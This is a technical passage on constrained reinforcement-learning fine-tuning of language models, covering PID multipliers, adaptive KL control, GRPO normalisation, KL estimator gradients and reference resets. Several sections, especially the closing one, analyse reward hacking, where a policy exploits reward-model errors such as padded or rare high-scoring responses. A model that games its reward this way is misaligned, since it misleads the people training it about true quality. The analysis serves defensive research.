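The controller also enforces an equality, so it raises the divergence when it is below the target. If the target is 6 nats and the divergence is 3, $\beta$ falls and the policy moves away from the reference until the divergence reaches 6. This is useful for comparing models at equal distances from the reference, but someone who only wants an upper limit has no reason to push the policy further away. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones,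 and went back to fixed coefficients for summarisation.

They call their rule a proportional controller, but each $\beta$ is a multiple of the last, so the logarithm of $\beta$ adds up past errors, much as $\lambda$ adds up past violations. The rule is therefore close to a primal-dual update on a logarithmic scale.

Setting a target for KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a run will meet it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive KL control and tried initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, but still discarded every run whose final divergence exceeded 20. In the researchers' experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

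### Why multipliers lag and overshoot

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the difficulty in terms of control engineering. An ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The total keeps growing until the violation ends, so the multiplier peaks just as the policy gets back within the limit. The multiplier then takes time to come down, so the policy moves further inside the limit than it needs to.

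Their remedy adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to an increase since the last batch. With $\Delta$ for the current violation, $I$ for the running total and $\partial$ for the increase (zero if the cost fell), the rule is

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial).$$

The table applies both rules to an invented sequence of mean lengths, with a limit of 200 tokens and a first batch exactly at the limit. Both rules use $K_I = 0.00001$, and the full rule also uses $K_P = K_D = 0.00002$. In real training the lengths would respond to the multiplier, but here they are set in advance to make the timing easier to see.

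| Batch | Mean length | Violation | $\lambda$, integral only | $\lambda$, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | +30 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 250 | +50 | 0.0008 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 240 | +40 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 210 | +10 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 190 | −10 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

The integral multiplier peaks in batch 4, when the violation is almost gone, while the PID multiplier peaks in batch 2, at the same time as the violation.

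A differential equation shows why the swings persist. If $f$ is the loss, $g$ the violation, $x$ the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ the multiplier's step size, training in continuous time follows

$$\ddot x + A\,\dot x + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. The friction comes from the curvature of the loss and the constraint, so if both are nearly linear, there is little to damp the oscillation. The proportional term adds $K_P \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, and this addition can never make the friction negative.

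Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots that had to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, contact oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings. Raising the integral gain also removed it, but then the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In a noisy task, the derivative term prevented overshoot.

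*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the mean safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without. The benefit of PID control seems to depend on the task, and neither paper tested language models.

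*Pixelis* (2026) applies PID control to a KL coefficient while training an 8-billion-parameter model to reason over images. The target is 0.15 nats per token, within a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20, and the controller multiplies $\beta$ by a factor calculated from the proportional, integral and derivative terms. If the divergence jumps from 0.15 to 0.30 with no earlier error, $\beta$ rises by 6.75%. The controller smooths its measurements and omits the derivative term for the first 100 steps. Noise is a good reason for both precautions. In the five-response example, response lengths have a standard deviation of 141 tokens, so the difference between the means of two batches of 512 responses has a standard error of about 9 tokens. A derivative term would respond to much of this noise as if it were a trend.

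### Momentum, bounds and scale

The optimiser can add its own delay. Many optimisers use momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the running average of the violations in the table is still +8.8 tokens in batch 5, so the multiplier would keep rising even though the policy is already 10 tokens below the limit. Using low or zero momentum for the multiplier avoids this, whatever the setting for the policy.

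A large multiplier $\lambda$ also causes very large policy updates, because it scales up the cost term in the combined signal $r - \lambda c$. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues divide the signal by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 9$, for example, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. For several constraints, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a softmax, which turns unrestricted numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The ratio between a constraint's weight and the reward's can still grow without limit, so in principle the softmax doesn't rule out any solution. If a limit is impossible to meet, the policy still loses its reward, but its updates stay a reasonable size.

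A cruder method is to cap the multiplier at a fixed value. *Pixelis* keeps $\beta$ between 0.001 and 100, so a limit that needed a coefficient of 200 would not be enforced.

Even with feedback, enforcing a limit still depends partly on the reward's scale. Doubling every reward doubles the multiplier needed to enforce the limit, so a controller with the same settings takes longer to reach that multiplier. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient. With this change, runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 behaved almost identically in their experiments.

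### Why the average can converge when the last policy doesn't

Many convergence results for primal-dual training concern the average of all the policies and multipliers along the way. A game with two numbers shows how the average can settle while the current values do not. One player raises $x$ in proportion to $y$, and the other lowers $y$ in proportion to $x$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

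The solution is $(0,0)$, but each update moves the pair at right angles to the direction of the solution. The pair therefore circles the solution and gets about 0.5% further away with every update. Starting at a distance of 1, it completes a circle in about 63 updates and ends at a distance of 1.37. The average of those 63 positions is 0.06 from the solution, because positions on opposite sides cancel.

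However, a developer deploys the last policy, not the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) therefore uses optimistic updates, which correct each step with a prediction of the next gradient. In the simplest version, the update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of the current gradient $g_t$. If both players in the game above do this, the pair spirals inwards towards the solution, and its distance from it shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

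Adding up $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ over time gives the sum of all the gradients plus the latest one, so an optimistic multiplier is a proportional-integral controller with equal gains, apart from the floor at zero. With the lengths in the table, it peaks at 0.0016 in batch 3, one batch before the ordinary multiplier. By batch 4 it has fallen to 0.0014, although the mean length is still 10 tokens over the limit.

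Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multipliers, the error of the last policy and multipliers shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with some margin, that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$, and that training can set the policy's probabilities freely. For neural networks, they prove only convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the estimation error and on $p_{\min}$. For whole responses, $p_{\min}$ is tiny, since even if each token had a probability of 0.5, a 200-token response would have a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$.

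Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful within a safety limit. The version with optimistic updates met the limit and kept its rewards competitive, while the standard version became less safe. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that optimistic updates are more robust to bad settings, but it does not show whether they improve on a well-tuned standard run.

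### The trouble with group normalisation

GRPO raises a further problem, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. The obvious way to add a constraint is to combine the reward and the cost first, as $S = \lambda_R R - \lambda_C C$, and then normalise $S$. Girgis and colleagues show what this does to the weights. Expressed in terms of a reward and a cost that each have a standard deviation of 1, the effective weights are

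$$\tilde\lambda_R = \lambda_R\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \tilde\lambda_C = \lambda_C\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}.$$

Suppose the reward has a spread of 0.5 and the cost a spread of 0.1, the two are uncorrelated, and both multipliers are 1. Then $\sigma_S = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.01} = 0.51$, and the effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20. Raising the cost's multiplier to 5 makes both weights 0.71, so the reward loses 28% of its weight even though its own multiplier hasn't changed. Any other constraint would lose the same share.

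This is only partly a fault. Within one group, the reward and the cost have the same denominator, so their weights in the original units are still in the ratio $\lambda_R : \lambda_C$, as the Lagrangian requires. But the size of the group's update changes relative to other groups' updates. The multiplier therefore also affects how much each prompt counts, and a controller designed for a steady response to its adjustments doesn't get one.

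Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, so equal multipliers give equal weights. They acknowledge that this no longer preserves the original Lagrangian. In the example, the cost counts five times as much against the reward, in the original units, as it does in the Lagrangian. A constant factor would leave the solution unchanged, because the multiplier could settle at a fifth of its former value, but this factor varies between prompts. If a violation has a cost of 1 and any other response a cost of 0, a single violation in a group of 64 has a normalised cost of 7.9, while each violation in a group where half the responses violate the limit has a normalised cost of 1. A policy trained this way may therefore meet the limit without being the best policy that does.

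Separate normalisation helped in all three test settings. In a small grid world, an agent had to avoid lava and low battery, with a limit of 1% on each. Normalising the combined signal pushed both violation rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards 1%, so the agent used the freedom the limits allowed, and results varied less between runs.

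The second test trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance on each of three safety rules. On real scenes, compliance with the rule about staying in the drivable area was 78.9% before this training, 88.7% with combined normalisation and 92.8% with separate normalisation. The route-progress score was lower with separate normalisation (0.796) than with combined normalisation (0.868). Avoidance of at-fault collisions reached only 95.7%, so even the better method clearly missed two of the three targets.

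Experiments on school mathematics minimised length subject to constraints on correctness and format. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 73.1% with combined normalisation and 88.7% with separate normalisation, at average lengths of 120 and 257 tokens. With combined normalisation, the policy shortened its answers in ways that made them less accurate, which the correctness constraint was meant to prevent. A PPO version with ordinary multipliers reached a similar accuracy of 89.1%, but used 328 tokens and needed a value function.

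### Finding the multiplier outside the training loop

The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes it possible to avoid feedback during training. A developer can sample responses from the reference model, weight each by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, and estimate the mean cost of the best policy for any multiplier without training it. The multiplier then minimises the dual function

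$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d.$$

$D$ is convex and its slope is the limit minus the mean cost, so the multiplier is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues describe a one-shot method, published by Huang and colleagues in 2024, that finds the multiplier this way and then trains the policy once with it fixed.

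The accuracy of the estimate depends on the reference samples. In the five-response example, a set of 64 samples has a 94% chance of containing no E, the exploit. If E is missing and the other four responses appear in their usual proportions, the calculation gives a multiplier of about 0.0020 for a limit of 200 tokens. A policy trained to the optimum with that penalty would still produce E and would average 210 tokens. The method is least reliable for responses that the reference model rarely gives, which include the worst exploits.

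Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy with the current multiplier, sample 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, move the multiplier in proportion to the measured violation, and train again. If each round finds the true optimum, the multiplier oscillates little. In the example, a step size of 0.00005 takes the mean length from 249 tokens to 202 in one round and to almost exactly 200 in the next. Every change to the multiplier requires a long policy optimisation. Zhang and colleagues keep this manageable by starting from the one-shot multiplier and running one epoch of direct preference optimisation per round, which trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop.

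They prove that both methods come close to the best constrained policy. The possible shortfall in reward and error in the constraint shrink with the square root of $\nu$, which measures how imperfectly the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, so making them ten times smaller requires a $\nu$ a hundred times smaller. For similar multipliers, the bound on the constraint error is tighter for the one-shot method, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer repeated adjustment.

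Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support repeated adjustment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model under seven different requirements for improved safety, using the one-shot and repeated methods for the same number of epochs. The one-shot policies fell short of the loose requirements and overshot the strict ones, while the repeatedly adjusted policies followed the requirements more closely and were more helpful at a given level of safety. In a second experiment with 14 combinations of minimum harmlessness and humour, the policies generally met both requirements. The gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 points under one of the loosest combinations to −0.02 under the strictest. The scores came from the same kind of learned models that guided the training, so they measure whether the method enforces its limits but are weak evidence of true safety.

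### Truncation, rejection and stopping

Some mechanisms enforce a limit without a multiplier. Stopping generation after a fixed number of tokens limits the length of every response, but may leave the last sentence incomplete. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that ended with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. For labellers, they generated continuations until one had a full stop in that range, then cut it off there. During training, they gave every continuation without such a full stop a fixed reward of −1.

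A fixed score of this kind is still a penalty, so training can still favour breaking the limit. The rewards were scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses. If every well-formed continuation of a prompt scored below −1, the policy would earn a higher reward by leaving out the full stop.

Rejecting unwanted responses at deployment bans them outright. If a reference model's response passes the test with probability $p$, the accepted responses have a divergence of $-\log p$ from the reference model. In the five-response example, a ban on responses over 200 tokens accepts 79.9% of samples and adds 0.22 nats. If the program instead rejects long responses only during training, dropping them from each batch before computing the update, the policy receives no direct signal to avoid them and may keep producing them after training.

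A developer can also build the ban into the reward by setting the reward to zero whenever a response breaks any rule. Girgis and colleagues tried this in the driving experiment, where the overall score already worked that way. The score on real scenes fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612, while the constrained version with separate normalisation reached 0.774. A plan that breaks one rule gets the same zero as a plan that breaks all of them, so a group in which every plan breaks a rule provides no training signal.

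The simplest way to strictly enforce a KL limit is to stop training when the measured divergence reaches a chosen value. This keeps the policy within the limit, apart from measurement error, but its reward is usually lower than the best available at that divergence. In an experiment with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best reward for each divergence. After 2 million training samples, the policy's reward was still significantly below this estimate, and further training largely closed the gap. A controller that holds the divergence steady allows this further training, which a stopping rule prevents.

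PPO's clipping restrains each update but not the total drift from the starting policy, so it belongs in none of these categories. For nearby policies, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their parameters. Twenty updates of 0.01 nats each, all in the same direction, therefore end about 4 nats from the start, although their individual divergences add up to only 0.2 nats.

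### Enforcing a limit at inference time

A limit can also apply when the model answers, without any training. Chittepu and colleagues sample responses from a frozen model on a small set of prompts, then use the dual function above to find the multiplier $\lambda$ by binary search. With a search range from 0 to 2, ten halvings locate it to within 0.002. At deployment, the system generates $N$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$ (best-of-$N$). Changing the limit requires only a new search, but every answer requires generating $N$ responses.

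They argue that for methods that choose between complete responses, the multiplier corresponds directly to the solution of the constrained problem. This holds for the exponential policy, but best-of-$N$ is a different policy. In the five-response example, the multiplier for 200 tokens at $\beta = 1$ is 0.0026. At that value, best-of-$N$ with 64 samples returns the padded answer C about 94% of the time and E otherwise, averaging 394 tokens. If the multiplier is raised to 0.0034, best-of-$N$ returns A instead of C, and the average drops to 112. The change would be more gradual over many prompts, but calibrating the multiplier on the selection procedure in use would be safer.

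Their theorem guarantees little about the accuracy of the search here, because its error bound grows exponentially with the range of scores divided by $\beta$. The bound exceeds 10,000 if rewards and costs are at most 1 in absolute value, multipliers go up to 2, $\beta = 1$ and there are 64 samples per prompt.

The method did better in their experiments than these objections suggest. On two 3-billion-parameter models, best-of-$N$ exceeded the cost limit when the multiplier was below the calibrated value, and met the limit but lost helpfulness unnecessarily when the multiplier was above it. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning with a safety constraint still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall.

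Other methods steer the model token by token. Doing this exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation of each partial response. That is infeasible, so Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as a heuristic in this setting. Every token-level method they tried produced responses that scored lower for helpfulness on learned reward models than the starting model's responses.

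The choice of judge also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini rated the best-of-$N$ responses, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. The judge may well be merging the two qualities. The multiplier may also have mainly reduced features that the learned cost models penalise, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

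## Limiting divergence from a reference model

A KL limit restricts how far the policy can shift probability towards responses that the reference model rarely gives. Developers want the policy to stay close to the reference model partly because it is then more likely to keep that model's abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). But few people can intuitively judge how much a limit of 2 or 10 nats lets the policy change.

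### What a number of nats buys

The simplest way to interpret a limit on KL divergence is in terms of filtering. If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses pass a test, keeping only those responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the reference model is $-\log p$ nats. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows filtering with a test that 37% of responses pass, and a limit of 10 nats allows a test that one response in 22,000 passes.

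A limit on KL divergence also caps the probability of any particular response. In the five-response example, the reference model produces the exploit E 0.1% of the time. A policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can produce it at most 3.7% of the time, and a policy within 1 nat at most 22%.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score, offers another scale. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses tie, choosing the best of $n$ multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, so its log ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. For the winning response, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, and the divergence is

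$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Several earlier papers used this formula as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, so the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the five-response example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.46 nats, and the formula gives 1.84. The error comes from drawing the same response more than once, so it almost vanishes for long responses. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for $n = 16$ is at most 0.0005 nats.

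The table also shows two limits on the improvement gained by diverging from the reference model. The win rate is how often the chosen response outscores a new sample from the reference model, and Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most $n/(n+1)$.

| $n$ | KL (nats), at most | Win rate, at most | Gain in score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.13 σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.92 σ |
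| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.52 σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.44 σ |

The last column uses a result from Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Suppose the reference model's scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any policy,

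$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

A policy with a divergence of two nats from the reference model can raise the mean score by at most $2\sigma$, and doubling that limit takes four times the divergence. Mroueh points out that no better algorithm can exceed the limit, since it depends only on the reference model's scores. If the scores are exactly normal, the exponential policy from the earlier section reaches the limit, raising the mean score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ with a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. Best-of-16 comes close, with a gain of $1.77\sigma$.

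The sub-Gaussian assumption is especially important when the reward model has exploits. The scores in the five-response example have a standard deviation of 0.72. If that were a valid $\sigma$, a divergence of 6.91 nats could raise the expected score by at most 2.67 points, yet the policy that always gives E gains 5.09. One rare response with a score of 6 makes the tail too heavy for that $\sigma$. Mroueh shows that for one class of heavier tails the upper bound includes an additional term proportional to the divergence, and suggests such tails as a way to achieve larger improvements. With an imperfect reward model, these tails may consist largely of exploits, so a score that rises faster than the square-root curve is suspect.

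### Per response or per token

A language model writes one token at a time, and its divergence on a whole response is the expected sum of its divergences at each token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write this as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

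where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $T$ is the length of the response.

A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats of divergence over a 1,000-token response, but only 1 nat over a 100-token response. Ten nats is enough for the policy to produce only responses that pass a test which one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses would pass. The policy can also meet a per-token limit by padding. If it adds 500 tokens that match the reference model's probabilities exactly, the average falls while the total stays the same. A limit on the total instead favours short responses, because each further token adds to the expected divergence or leaves it unchanged.

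Whether a KL target is per token or per sequence also matters when comparing experiments. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 6 nats for continuations of up to 24 tokens, or about 0.25 nats per token. *Pixelis* used a lower target of 0.15 nats per token, but that would come to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens.

### The two directions

Swapping the two models in the KL divergence changes what it penalises. The table compares two changes to the reference model in the five-response example. One raises the probability of the exploit E from 0.1% to 10%, and the other cuts that of the poor answer D from 29.9% to 0.1%. Both keep the relative proportions of the remaining responses the same.

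| Change | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| E rises to 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| D falls to 0.1% | 0.35 | 1.46 |

The standard direction averages over the policy's responses, and it is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. The swapped direction averages over the reference model's responses, and it is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference model often gives. If the policy never gives one of those responses, the swapped divergence is infinite. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, almost never returns a low-scoring response. By Mroueh's formulas, its divergence is at most 1.84 nats in the standard direction and 12.2 nats in the swapped one.

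The direction of the penalty therefore affects how well it restrains exploits. Tang and Munos give the best policy under a swapped penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\nu - r(y)},$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 2$, this policy gives the exploit E 60% of the time, compared with 1.2% under the standard penalty. Raising $\beta$ to about 5.4 brings E back down to 1.2%, but then the mean proxy reward is 1.05 instead of 1.20. The swapped direction does more to preserve the variety of the reference model's responses, which is a different aim.

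The term "reverse KL" refers to different directions in different papers. Tang and Munos use it for the swapped direction, while *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses it for the standard one.

### Good estimates with wrong gradients

Training needs the gradient of the divergence as well as its value, and a formula that estimates one correctly can get the other wrong. Three common formulas are K1, which is the log ratio; K2, which is half its square; and K3, the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, which is $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's.

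In the earlier case of two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.368 nats, and its slope with respect to the first response's probability is 2.20. The table shows the average results when a program samples responses from the policy, calculates each formula and differentiates it.

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient |
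|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.285 | 2.20 |
| K3 | 0.368 | 4.44 |
| correct | 0.368 | 2.20 |

*EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same pattern in general. Of the three estimators, only K2 has the correct gradient, though its value is wrong. K1 and K3 both have the correct value, but K3's gradient is that of the KL divergence in the swapped direction.

A change in the policy affects the divergence in two ways. It changes the log ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Differentiating the formula for an estimate of the divergence on fixed samples misses the second effect. For the K1 estimator, the second effect is the whole gradient, because the first averages to zero.

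Each formula's gradient is a weight times the direction that makes the sampled response more probable. The weight is 1 for K1, the log ratio for K2 and $1-u$ for K3. If the exploit's probability has risen from 0.1% to 91.6%, its weight is 6.8 under K2 but just under 1 under K3, where it can never exceed 1. Most of K3's effect comes from responses that the policy has made less probable, as expected from the swapped direction.

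A program can subtract the KL term from each response's reward before calculating advantages, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that K1 gives an unbiased gradient in the reward, but a gradient that averages zero in the loss. K3 in the reward gives a biased gradient. In the two-response example, that gradient averages −2.25, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty would push the policy further from the reference model.

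These errors also affect adjustable multipliers. With K1 in the loss, the controller measures the divergence correctly and keeps raising the multiplier to enforce the limit, but the larger multiplier only adds noise. With K3 in the loss, a controller may well bring the divergence down to the limit, but the resulting policy generally won't have the highest reward possible within that limit.

Tang and Munos found such problems in popular open-source code and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which puts K3 in the loss. They also describe an error specific to sequences. An early token affects which text follows, and so how far the policy diverges later, but code that treats each token's divergence separately ignores this effect. Multiplying each token's gradient by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response corrects the error.

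Tang and Munos tested how much the errors matter in two settings. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for matching the correct answer. K1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence, since it provided no restraint. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar results because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. In the second setting, the reference was a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from the 8-billion-parameter policy, and the only aim was to reduce the divergence between them. K3 made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster. Tang and Munos suspect that long reinforcement learning runs, in which the policy moves far from the reference,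 could also expose the difference, but they did not test this.

### Which model to use as the reference

The reference is usually the starting model. Its main advantage is that the reward model's training data often comes from it or a closely related model, so the scores are likely to be most accurate near it.

A better model can also serve as the reference, as in the 70-billion-parameter experiment. Exploits may then require more divergence. If the better model gave E a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, a policy that always gave E would have a divergence of 9.2 nats instead of 6.9. However, the policy no longer starts at zero divergence, so it may exceed the limit from the first step, and a small network may be unable to meet a tight limit.

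The reference model can also be updated during training to follow the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes using an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, so that the reference changes gradually. A simpler method replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy from time to time.

### Reference resets in a long run

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used resets of the reference model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours. The model was trained on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards, using a KL coefficient of 0.0001. As training progressed, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates, so the developers periodically copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser. They usually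 did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

1. Run 1 covered every task except instruction following. Validation scores improved, then became unstable and fell.
2. Run 2 began with a reset and kept the same settings. Scores improved again while response length stayed fairly stable.
3. Run 3 added the instruction data and continued until responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop.
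4. Runs 4 and 5 added a penalty for responses that did not end properly. Progress then levelled off.
5. Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 and included two resets. Scores and response length both rose.
6. Run 8 doubled the maximum context length to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses per prompt. Gains on hard mathematics were marginal, and other subjects improved more.

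By the end of training, the model had improved on the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, according to the abstract, although the results section gives 15.7% for mathematics. Part of the improvement on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tags.

When the developers extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on programming contest problems dropped sharply. This suggests that the reset helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference, because every reset also restarted the optimiser and several coincided with other changes.

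When the reference is reset to the latest copy of the policy, a KL limit restricts each round of optimisation but not the total divergence from the original reference. Each round with a penalty of $\beta$ multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, up to a constant. If every round reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds therefore lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$, as Ackermann and colleagues also show. In the five-response example with $\beta = 2$, the exploit's share is 1.2% after one round, 11.4% after two and 91.6% after four.

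By this calculation, a smaller penalty should work as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They reset the reference model at regular intervals and used a gold reward model to compare the policy's summaries with reference summaries.

| Policy | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
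| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no penalty value with a fixed reference matched the results with resets. The proposed explanation is that continuing each round after the reward levels off moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its weights have little effect on the reward and the reward model is more accurate. These longer rounds need many more gradient steps. The advantage of resets was much less consistent in a second experiment on following general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, resets won 17.4% of comparisons, compared with 16.9% for a fixed reference, but with a 3-billion-parameter model they won 49.2%, compared with 52.8%.

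### What laboratories do

Practice differs most for verifiable rewards. Mistral removed the KL penalty entirely for its first reasoning models (*Magistral*, 2025) because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway, and keeping a second model in use took more computation than the developers thought worthwhile. For a 24-billion-parameter model, the reference model's weights alone take about 48 GB of memory at two bytes each.

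The first reason is an argument against a weak penalty, not against limiting divergence. At NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, for example, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the objective. A larger coefficient or an adaptive controller could have kept the policy closer to the reference model, though the policy might then have learned less.

Liu and colleagues kept a small KL penalty because it made training more stable and slowed the loss of entropy. They acknowledge that several recent recipes, including DAPO and VAPO, drop the penalty because reasoning models naturally diverge during training. In their view, this argument applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so drift could do more harm.

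According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the policy move further from the base model, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. In Ackermann and colleagues' own experiments on school mathematics with a rule-based reward, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was half a percentage point. When a language model judged the answers instead, both models did better with the penalty.

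## Whether a KL limit prevents reward hacking

Developers limit KL divergence mainly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses that the reference model often gives, because it learned from comparisons of such responses.
2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model still mostly gives such responses.
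3. The policy's average proxy reward therefore stays close to its average true reward.
4. The policy can improve by a useful amount within the limit.

The argument needs all four steps, and each can fail without the others.

### Errors close to the reference model

Some of a reward model's errors are random. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that selecting responses for their proxy scores then raises the true reward by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy:

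$$\frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a 2-point gain in proxy reward brings a 1-point gain in true reward. The proxy reward rises more than the true reward, but the true reward never falls.

Systematic errors do more harm. In the five-response example, the reference model gives the padded answer C 20% of the time, so the reward model should judge C accurately. It still scores C above the better answer, A. Moving all of A's probability to C produces a KL divergence of only 0.46 nats, which a KL limit loose enough to be useful would allow.

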